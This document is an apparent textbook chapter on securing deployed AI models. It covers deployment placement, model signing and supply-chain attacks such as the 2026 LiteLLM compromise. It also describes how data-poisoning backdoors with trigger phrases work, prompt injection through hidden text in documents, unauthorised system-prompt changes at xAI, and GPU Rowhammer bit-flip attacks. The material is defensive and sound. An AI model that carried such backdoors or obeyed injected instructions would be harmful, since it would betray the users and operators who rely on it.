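Suppose that on premises the plant holds the weights and runs the model on its own server. In the cloud, it queries a provider's model and never receives the weights. At the edge, the plant owns the gateway and decides when to install updates, while the manufacturer writes the gateway's software.

| | Plant's own server | Provider's cloud interface | Gateway beside the pump |
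|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | The plant locks the server room. Evidence: its own entry log. | The provider guards the data centre. Evidence: an independent audit report. | The plant locks the cabinet, but visitors and contractors pass it. Evidence: seals, tamper alarms and inspection rounds. |
| Patching | The plant installs patches. Evidence: its own vulnerability scans. | The provider patches its servers, and the plant patches its connecting program. Evidence: an audit report and a penetration-test summary. | The manufacturer writes patches and the plant installs them. Evidence: the version each gateway reports, plus spot checks. |
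| Custody of weights | The plant stores them. Evidence: a match with the developer's published hash. | The provider stores them. Evidence: whatever proof of integrity checks it agrees to supply. | The plant keeps a master copy, and each gateway holds another. Evidence: hashes read from the devices. |
| Version changes | The plant decides. Evidence: its change record and test results. | The provider decides, within the contract. Evidence: advance notices and the plant's own repeated tests. | The plant decides, but some gateways may miss an update. Evidence: an inventory of installed versions. |
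| Network dependence | The plant maintains its local network. Evidence: a test with the internet link disconnected. | The plant and its telecoms company maintain the link that every prediction needs. Evidence: connection logs. | The plant maintains a link for updates and work orders, but predictions continue without it. Evidence: a test with the cable unplugged. |
| Spare capacity | The plant buys a second server. Evidence: a test of switching to it. | The provider keeps spare machines. Evidence: its outage record and the contract's availability target. | The plant keeps spare gateways in a storeroom. Evidence: a stock check and a trial replacement. |
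| Logging | The plant records everything. Evidence: the complete logs. | The plant records what it sends and receives, and the provider records the rest. Evidence: the provider's logs, if the contract grants access. | The gateway stores logs and the plant collects them. Evidence: the collected logs, with numbered entries to reveal gaps. |
| Recovery | The plant restores the system. Evidence: a timed rehearsal. | The provider restores the service while the plant works without it. Evidence: incident reports and joint exercises. | A technician replaces or reloads the gateway on site. Evidence: a timed replacement. |

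Some cloud services are more open than this. If the plant rents only machines and loads its own weights, CoSAI leaves the operating system, serving software and monitoring to the customer, and the computing hardware, storage and networking to the provider. The plant's duties are then mostly the same as on premises, except that the provider handles physical access and broken hardware. CoSAI's overview of the service types marks every layer of a rented-machine service as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although its definitions of the two terms contradict each other. The detailed lists in CoSAI's appendix are a better basis for a contract.

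A customer that chooses its own models in the cloud can also restrict which ones its staff may deploy. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security* describes a rule, still labelled a preview, that blocks any model not on an approved list. Microsoft advises customers to test the rule by trying to deploy one approved model and one unapproved model. The test gives the plant its own evidence, but only about its own deployments. To learn what is running on the provider's hardware, the plant would have to trust the provider or use attestation, a signed statement from the hardware.

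ETSI requires system operators to tell end-users before updating a model. It requires developers to notify operators of security updates, but only recommends that they help operators prepare for other model changes, for instance with versioned interfaces that let a customer keep requesting a particular version. As a cloud customer, the plant could therefore have a duty to warn its maintenance planners about a change that nobody has told it about. It can avoid this by writing a notice period and a fixed version into the contract.

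### How much a provider's evidence is worth

CoSAI says customers of a cloud provider should get at least a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests and service-level commitments for incidents. In the SOC 2 report, an independent auditor describes whether the provider's controls worked over a period, usually several months. The report is most useful for physical access and patching, which the plant cannot inspect. It gives little information about the quality of the predictions, and a provider could pass the audit with a model that misses half of all pump failures. A service-level commitment is weaker evidence because it is only a promise. The plant should therefore also ask for the provider's record of past outages.

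The Cloud Security Alliance has its own scheme, STAR for AI, built on a questionnaire of 320 questions. Providers assess themselves at Level 1, and an outside auditor checks them at Level 2. Neither level proves that a provider complies with the EU AI Act. Bregkou reports that the Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 objectives, partly covers 112 and does not cover the other 85. These figures show how far the matrix goes beyond the Act, but working out how much of the Act a certified provider has met would require checking the Act's requirements against the matrix.

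Other evidence is available only if the contract provides for it. The Cloud Security Alliance wants every service agreement to include terms on change management, logging, incident communication, audit rights, termination and portability. In the pump example, after two years the provider may have retrained its model on hundreds of the plant's repairs. The Alliance tells customers to secure the right to export their data, but that data would not include the retrained weights. If the plant wants to take the improved model with it when it leaves, it has to negotiate for that separately.

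The plant can also produce evidence by rehearsing with its provider. The Alliance recommends simulating a security incident that the provider has reported. The plant could time how long the message takes to get from the provider's support desk to someone who can send a mechanic to the pump. If the provider emails an account manager who works office hours, a warning sent on Friday night could go unread until Monday.

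### Whether confidentiality, integrity or availability comes first

Each placement makes some losses more likely than others. On the plant's own server, the readings and weights stay on site, but one broken machine can stop the predictions, so availability needs the most work. Using the cloud interface also puts confidentiality at risk, because the readings go to another company. Vibration data can reveal how many hours a production line runs, which could be useful to a competitor. On the gateway, someone with the right tools might copy the weights or alter the software in a few minutes, so integrity and the confidentiality of the weights need more protection there than in a locked server room.

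How much each loss matters depends on the pump. Suppose the pump circulates cooling water and a standby starts automatically when it fails. The plant then has to make a repair after a missed prediction, and the most damaging event may be a leak of production data. Confidentiality could reasonably be the first priority, especially in the cloud.

If the pump moves hot solvent and a burst seal could burn someone, integrity comes first whether the system runs on premises, in the cloud or at the edge. A false all-clear is more dangerous than no answer because it gives staff no reason to check the pump. If they notice that the predictions have stopped, they can return to inspecting it on a fixed schedule. NIST's moderate baseline suits the cooling-water pump, but a plant with the solvent pump should probably start from the high-impact baseline.

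Availability becomes the priority when the plant has no fallback. This can happen gradually if the model works well for a year and managers cancel the inspection rounds, because the next outage will then leave the pump unmonitored. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to keep manual alternatives, train people to use them, define what triggers the switch and set a maximum acceptable interruption for each process. For the pump, that limit depends mainly on how much warning the model gives. A model that detects worn bearings three weeks before they fail can usually be down for a day without much harm. If the plant later uses the model to stop the pump within two seconds of a fault, even a short network failure matters, and the pump needs a fail-safe that works without the model.

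### Why no placement is safest in every row

Features that help a placement in one row of the comparison tend to hurt it in another. The gateway can work without a network because it is beside the pump, but that also puts it within reach of anyone who walks past. The cloud provider can afford guards and spare accelerators because it serves many customers, but it is unlikely to keep an old version running for one of them, and a fault in its service can affect them all. The plant can check the weights and refuse an update if it runs its own server. However, if it has no IT staff at weekends, it may not be able to restart a failed machine until Monday, whereas a provider would have replaced it within the hour.

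A single row can rule a placement out, so counting which placement wins the most rows would not settle the choice. If the solvent pump were at a remote site with an unreliable connection, network dependence alone could rule out the cloud. The plant would then compare the server with the gateway on physical access and on how quickly someone could repair each. A company with cooling-water pumps at twenty small sites might sensibly choose the cloud, because a missed prediction does little harm and nobody at those sites could maintain a server.

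Many plants will combine placements, for example by making predictions on the gateway and retraining the model in the cloud. The provider's specialists then handle the training, but the plant takes on duties from both columns. It has to protect the cabinet and negotiate with the provider, and its repair records still leave the site. It also has to name someone to check that each gateway has installed the model the cloud sent, because the provider's audit report will not cover that step.

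## How can an operator tell that a model and its software are the ones it approved?

After a provider retrains the pump model in the cloud, the plant has to check that every gateway installed the version it approved. Operators use cryptographic hashes to detect changes to a file and digital signatures to check who released it. A file name or version number is not enough, because someone who replaces the file can keep both.

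### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line system prompt or 140 gigabytes of weights. Two different files can in principle share a hash, but finding such a pair by trying files at random would take about 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

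The plant can therefore record the hash of the approved weights, recalculate it on each gateway and compare the two. This detects accidental corruption, such as data lost in transfer, as well as tampering. However, a hash doesn't show where a file came from. If a developer lists the hash on the same page as the download, an intruder who controls the page can replace both.

A digital signature lets a customer check that a file is the one the developer signed. It relies on two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the developer keeps secret and a public key that the developer publishes. To sign a file, the developer's software calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the private key. The customer still has to be sure that the public key belongs to the developer, and anyone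 who steals the private key can sign files as the developer.

### Signing a model, step by step

A large model usually consists of many files, including weights in several parts, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The model-signing specification from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, avoids this by covering all the files with one signature. With Sigstore, a free signing service that the specification supports, the process has five steps:

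1. The developer's program calculates the hash of every file in the model.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. Changing one weight changes that file's hash, which then no longer matches the signed list.
4. It records the signature in a public log, which accepts new entries but makes any later change to old ones detectable.
5. Before loading the model, the operator's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

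The signature goes into a separate file beside the model, so the developer doesn't have to alter the weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers in this file. The innermost is the manifest, written in a standard format for statements about software. An envelope joins the manifest to its signature, and an outer "bundle" lets existing Sigstore tools read the file.

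The public log is important because Sigstore's certificates are valid for only a few minutes. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The program then discards the key after signing, so nobody can steal it later. The log entry proves that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. Developers who watch the log can also discover signatures that someone else made in their name. OpenSSF also supports ordinary key pairs and certificates, which suit a plant whose network has no internet connection but do not automatically create a public record.

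The identity check in the fifth step is easy to overlook, but it matters because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and produce a valid signature. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes both the expected identity and the login service that confirms it.

A developer's signature doesn't show that the operator approved the model. The newest version would carry that signature even if the plant had tested and rejected it, and so would an old version with a known flaw that an intruder had put back. After testing, the plant should therefore sign its own manifest covering the weights, system prompt and serving configuration, and record which manifest is current. Gateways would then load only that version.

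The safest practice is to check the files each time the system loads them, because they can change on disk after the download. Reading a large model's weights to calculate the hashes takes time, which the operator has to include in its recovery time objective. The check also has to run on software that an attacker has not altered, which secure boot is meant to ensure on edge devices.

Adoption is still at an early stage. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the project and has an interest in its success, says two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are "actively adopting" the standard. It is unclear from that wording how many of their models are signed. Some of the models an operator downloads will probably be unsigned, but the operator can still sign its own approved copies.

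### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them, so the operator has to verify them first. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a function named in the file. An attacker can choose a function that starts another program, which then runs with the access rights of whoever opened the file.

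Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has no place for such instructions. The file begins with a header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loading program only has to copy them into memory. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has also refused by default most of the instructions in pickle files that could do harm, though users can turn this protection off.

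A model in Safetensors format can still come with Python files, which some new architectures need and which the loading software will run if the operator allows it. This is another reason for the manifest to cover every file in the folder. A signed pickle file can still run code, so a signature doesn't replace a safe format. Safetensors files also benefit from signatures, because anyone could have changed the numbers in an unsigned one.

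### Bills of materials and build provenance

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, which a signature does not show. A bill of materials for AI also lists datasets and the base model the developer started from. If a library turns out to be malicious, the operator can search these lists for it instead of inspecting every server. The lists are useful only if they include indirect components, such as a library that another library installs.

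Build provenance is a record of how a file was built, including the source code version and the build system used. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades these records. Build level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires that service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

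An operator can use provenance to refuse any package that the developer's official pipeline did not build from the official source code. Provenance is harder to verify for weights. Independent experts can often rebuild a program from its source and compare the results, but repeating a large training run costs too much and would probably produce slightly different weights.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

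LiteLLM is open-source software that lets programs call more than 100 language models through one interface. Many organisations run it as their gateway, so it often stores the access keys for all their model providers.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers first broke into the Trivy project in late February 2026. Its maintainers replaced their credentials after disclosing the attack on 1 March, but according to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they did not revoke all the old ones at once. For a few days, an attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the replacements. Aqua Security (2026) has acknowledged "incomplete early containment".

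On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in build pipelines, by redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to code that steals credentials (OSV, *CVE-2026-33634*, 2026). A developer who had chosen an old version by its label could therefore have received the malware.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed whichever version of the Trivy scanner was newest, without checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, name two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could read these credentials, although it did not need them.

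The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They bypassed the official release process and did not change LiteLLM's public source code. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*.

Both versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. The code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft. A mistake by the attackers made this file start new copies of itself until the machine ran out of resources, and FutureSearch says this bug made the attack visible.

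Users would have found little help on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public report of the attack with comments, and somebody using the owner's account closed the report as "not planned", according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

### How long the malicious releases were available

Early accounts understated the exposure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 UTC, and counts 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads.

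PyPI's figures are the most reliable because it imposed the quarantine and runs the download service. It received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If PyPI counted from the upload of version 1.82.7, that report came at about 11:58 and the quarantine began at about 13:11. A quarantine at 11:25 would have come half an hour before that first report.

The download counts are easier to reconcile, because FutureSearch appears to have counted correctly but stopped too early. Its total works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute over 46 minutes, and PyPI's at about 780 a minute over 152 minutes.

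Neither total is a count of victims, because one build server may download a package many times and 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK of more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads, which is possible because many pipelines can reuse one stored copy of a package. This makes the estimate a poor guide to how many machines ran the malware.

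LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the malicious versions. However, the scanning scripts on the same page cover only jobs that started before 12:44, about 27 minutes before the quarantine began. An operator using the scripts should extend the search to 16:00.

### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. It says it moved security scans into isolated environments, separated validation from publishing, and began signing its container images. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent passwords with short-lived credentials for an approved pipeline. On 21 October 2026, attackers still got LiteLLM's approved pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

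*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a developer accidentally published the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attackers used it to enter the system, where they found a token with owner permissions for LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. They then stole tokens from two engineers.

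The attackers first tried to change the release process through a normal proposal but could not get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Until that week, publishing a release had also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes faster, so the attackers could start the release as one engineer and approve it as the other.

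The compromised LiteLLM release went out at about 11:40 UTC. The PyPI copy was available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the container images for about 2 hours and 40 minutes because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the package did not match the public source code for that release. One line added to the package's build settings, and absent from the public code, had brought in the malicious files.

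Checking the signature would not have revealed the problem, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the release. A model's signature likewise shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would still sign it.

### Which controls would have stopped the attacks

PyPI accepted the March releases because the attackers had valid credentials, and in October they controlled the official pipeline as well. The controls that would have worked both times do not require trust in the publisher's account.

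| Control | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator installs only fixed versions with known hashes | Yes, unless it updated its list during the attack | Yes, with the same exception |
| The operator waits three days before installing new releases | Yes, PyPI acted within three hours | Yes, LiteLLM removed the release within three hours |
| The operator compares packages with the public source code | Yes | Yes |
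| The operator accepts only releases signed by the official pipeline | Yes, if LiteLLM had been signing them | No, the pipeline signed the malware |
| The developer uses short-lived publishing credentials | Probably, if the scanner could not request them | No, the attackers used the approved pipeline |
| The developer requires approval from a physical device | No, the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Perhaps, but the owner's token could remove the rule |

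Fixing versions is the simplest of these controls, and the March attack is good evidence for it. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and was unaffected. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, or 88%, would have accepted the malicious versions. An operator who never chose LiteLLM could have installed a malicious version through one of these packages. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every component, including those that other packages bring in.

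An operator who specified an earlier version number would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers gave them new numbers. This would not have worked for trivy-action, where the attackers moved existing version labels to different code. PyPI therefore recommends lock files that contain hashes, and warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions.

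Fixed versions and waiting periods both delay security fixes, which can leave a known vulnerability open. PyPI advises combining a waiting period with vulnerability scanning, and notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. Waiting helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. The March malware drew attention by crashing machines, but malware with less obvious effects might have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

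Once the malware has run, the attackers already have the secrets, so removing the package is not enough. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. Trivy's experience suggests that operators should revoke all the old credentials at the same time, and LiteLLM's forgotten master key shows why they should check that each one has stopped working.

### Signatures that have to last for years

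An operator may need to check a signature long after the developer made it, because equipment such as a hospital scanner can stay in use for ten years. An archived known good state is of little use if nobody can verify it anymore, and a signature is no longer evidence once someone can forge one like it.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, so operators cannot yet tell whether the signatures they rely on are affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms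 now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

If it became practical to forge signatures made with a particular algorithm, an attacker could make a malicious model appear to be signed by a legitimate developer. Older genuine signatures would also become less useful, because a verifier could not distinguish them from forgeries. A public log entry would help by showing that a signature existed before the weakness became known, provided the log itself remained trustworthy. The operator could also compare its files with securely stored hashes, which requires no signature.

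Operators can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak by listing every place where their systems check a signature, which algorithm each uses and how long the signature must remain reliable. Archived models should come early, because an operator can verify them now with the existing signature and then sign them again with a post-quantum algorithm. If an operator waits until the old signatures can be forged, it will no longer be able to tell whether the archived copy is genuine.

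During the transition, a developer can sign each manifest with both a current and a post-quantum algorithm. The operator's software must require both signatures to be valid, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to forge the weaker. The extra storage is negligible compared with the size of a model. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, takes about 3,300 bytes at its middle security level, while one under a common current scheme takes 64.

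Replacing the software that checks signatures is likely to take more work. A server can usually get a new version in an ordinary update, but a device may have its checking method built into the chip. Before buying equipment that has to last ten years, an operator should ask whether the manufacturer can change the signature algorithm after delivery. Cloud customers can ask their provider when it will move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027.

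## What can change a model's behaviour after it has been approved?

A matching hash shows that a gateway holds the approved file, but the model can still behave differently than it did in the approval tests. The plant may retrain it on bad records. The model may follow instructions in a document, or an employee may rewrite the system prompt. A memory error can corrupt a weight after the server loads it, and a faulty chip can get the arithmetic wrong. Most of these changes leave the signed weights file untouched, so operators also have to check the running system.

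### Poisoned training data and documents

Tampering with the training data, known as data poisoning, often creates a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Approval tests are a weak defence because the testers don't know the trigger.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500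 poisoned documents through each training set. Each one contained the trigger followed by gibberish, so a model with a working backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller one.

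The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an operator does. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples, so it would probably have passed an operator's acceptance tests.

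Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent alter a database might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The figure of 250 also comes from language models, so it is little help in estimating how many examples would backdoor a pump predictor trained on a few thousand repair records. Operators should still count suspect examples rather than assume that a small percentage of them is safe.

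Reviewing a random sample of the data helps only if the sample is large enough. Suppose a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will see two or three of them on average, with an 8% chance of seeing none, and still has to recognise them. Limiting who can add data and recording the source of every example is more reliable. If a contractor's account is compromised, the operator can then remove everything added through it and retrain. The operator should also test each retrained model on data that no supplier can edit, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

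An attacker can poison a retrieval index without training the model. A single false document can outrank many correct ones if it matches the question more closely. If someone uploads a fake guide saying that the insurer never covers burst pipes, the assistant could repeat this the same afternoon. An old guide that nobody deleted can cause the same error. This kind of poisoning is easier to reverse, because the operator can delete the document and rebuild the index. To find the document quickly, the operator needs a record of who added each document and when, and the assistant should cite its sources.

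### Instructions hidden in content

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that the model will process. It works because an LLM receives the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but nothing guarantees that it will treat a document only as information.

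The person who wrote the instruction does not need access to the system. A customer could send the insurer a repair estimate with a line in white text telling the assistant to recommend full payment. The assistant would process that line even though the employee who opens the estimate would not see it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, using text hidden on a web page to make the assistant seek personal details from the user.

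A prompt injection usually affects only the conversations that include the injected text. It can last longer if the system saves what it has read, for example in a summary that it retrieves for later requests. The weights and the system prompt stay the same, so hashing them will not reveal the injection.

Input filters can catch familiar wording, and software can strip invisible text from documents before the model receives them. But an attacker can rephrase, so operators should assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they can do. The insurer's assistant could be allowed to read estimates but not to approve payments. It could also lose access to other customers' files and outgoing email while it handles a document from outside the company, because an injected instruction cannot leak data the assistant cannot read or send. If the assistant needs to take a risky action,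 ordinary program code should require an employee's approval, because an injection could override that rule if it were only in the system prompt.

The pump predictor is not exposed to this because it processes numbers instead of text, although false sensor readings could mislead it.

### Unauthorised changes to prompts and settings

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting on X about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company said the person had circumvented its review process but did not name them, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

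xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for incidents that automated systems miss. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents that year in which a modified prompt reached X users. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

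xAI did not explain how the employee bypassed the review, so outsiders cannot tell which control failed. Publishing the prompts lets the public comment on official changes, but it does not prove that the servers use the published version.

A review process is effective only if nobody can skip it. Servers should load only the prompt in the signed manifest, and signing a new manifest should require two people. A separate program can read the prompt from the running system every few minutes and compare it with the approved text. The same checks should cover settings such as temperature, numerical precision and filter thresholds, because changing them can alter the answers. These controls would not have stopped the instruction that Anthropic added to its coding agent in April 2026, since the company had authorised it. For approved changes, operators have to repeat their tests and release the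 new prompt to a small group first.

### Flipped bits in memory

Computers store each weight as a pattern of bits, and the effect of flipping one depends on its position. A common 16-bit format, FP16, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For most values, the weight equals:

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

In FP16, a weight of 0.046875, or 1.5 × 2^−5, has a stored exponent of 10, which is 01010 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the stored exponent to 26 (11010) and the weight to 1.5 × 2^11, or 3,072, which is 65,536 times too large. The same error is far worse in BF16, another 16-bit format, because it has eight exponent bits.

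| Flipped bit | New value in FP16 | New value in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046875 | 0.046875 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.046906 | 0.047119 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Sign bit | −0.046875 | −0.046875 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3,072 | About 1.6 × 10^37 |

Radiation and worn components can flip bits, and an attacker can flip them deliberately with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that neighbouring rows lose charge. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits on an Nvidia RTX A6000 with error correction switched off, after about 30 hours of testing for each of four memory banks. It flipped none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

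The researchers then used the flips against five image-recognition models. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80% to below 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits made almost no difference.

The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores check bits alongside the data. The version on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 3 of the 48 gigabytes of memory (6.5%), and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10%. That trade-off is reasonable for a model whose errors could injure someone, but a plant that has filled its card's memory might have to use a smaller model or buy another card.

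Attacks have improved quickly since then. GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and a 2026 attack called GDDRHammer produced 758. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached about 114,000 on the A6000 and 377,000 on an A5000, both with ECC off. That was enough for some flips to fall in the same block, which defeats ECC.

With ECC switched on, GPUThor still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each one disabled the card until it was reset, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. There were 94 such errors and one silent corruption, so ECC mostly turned wrong data into outages. GPUThor also used the remaining errors to gain full control of the host computer.

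These attacks require running programs on the GPU, so a plant that lets only its own inference software use the card is much less exposed than a provider whose customers share one. Lin and colleagues flipped bits on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, but not on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which many data centres use. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell cards that have ECC built into the memory chips switch it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

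OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power for research, passed on Nvidia's guidance in August. Nvidia recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. Updating the driver alone is not enough. Administrators should also watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets, although Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

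A flipped bit in the key-value cache, as well as in the weights, can also make a model's answers wrong. Serving software such as vLLM often processes a shared system prompt once and keeps the result in this cache for every later request. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, used software to flip single bits in this part of the cache while an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions. Flipping the highest fraction bit changed 13% of the correct answers to programming tasks, but only about 2% of the changed answers became wrong. On trivia questions, it changed 0.5% of the correct answers, and 59% of those became wrong. About 0.3% of correct answers therefore became wrong on both tasks, compared with 3.8% on harder multiple-choice questions.

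Most of the spoiled answers looked like ordinary mistakes and were mainly to questions the model sometimes got wrong anyway, so staff would have little reason to suspect the hardware. The vLLM maintainers declined a proposed fix because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their view is reasonable, since nobody has yet shown a physical attack that flips a bit in this long-lived part of the cache.

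### Faults without an attacker

A processor can also compute the wrong result from correct data without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Manufacturing defects or wear often cause it. Meta (2025) estimates that it now affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for bit flips caused by radiation. At that rate, a plant with eight accelerators has less than a 1% chance of having a faulty one, while a provider with 10,000 would expect about ten. Each faulty device may serve thousands of people before anyone traces the errors to it.

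Software usually checks for corrupted values by looking for infinity or "not a number", which misses most silent errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. About 25,000 of the simulations ended in silent errors, and 28,000 in a reported error or a hang. Among the corrupted values, 51% had become zero, 48% were wrong but valid numbers, and only 1% were infinity or "not a number".

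Meta tests its machines thoroughly during maintenance, covering all of them every 45 to 60 days. It also runs very short tests alongside normal work, and these cover the whole fleet within days. In an earlier account, Meta (2022) reported that the short tests found 70% of faults within 15 days, whereas the maintenance tests could take six months to find the same faults. But only the maintenance tests found the other 30%, so an operator needs both.

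Silent errors are worse during retraining because they can end up in the weights. The plant would then calculate a hash for the damaged model and approve it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that such errors can look like harmless numerical noise or cause lasting changes in the parameters. The paper proposes watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. The method worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

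Software faults can also degrade a model while its hardware works perfectly. Anthropic's postmortem from September 2025 describes three that overlapped:

| Bug | Cause | How many requests or users it affected |
|---|---|---|
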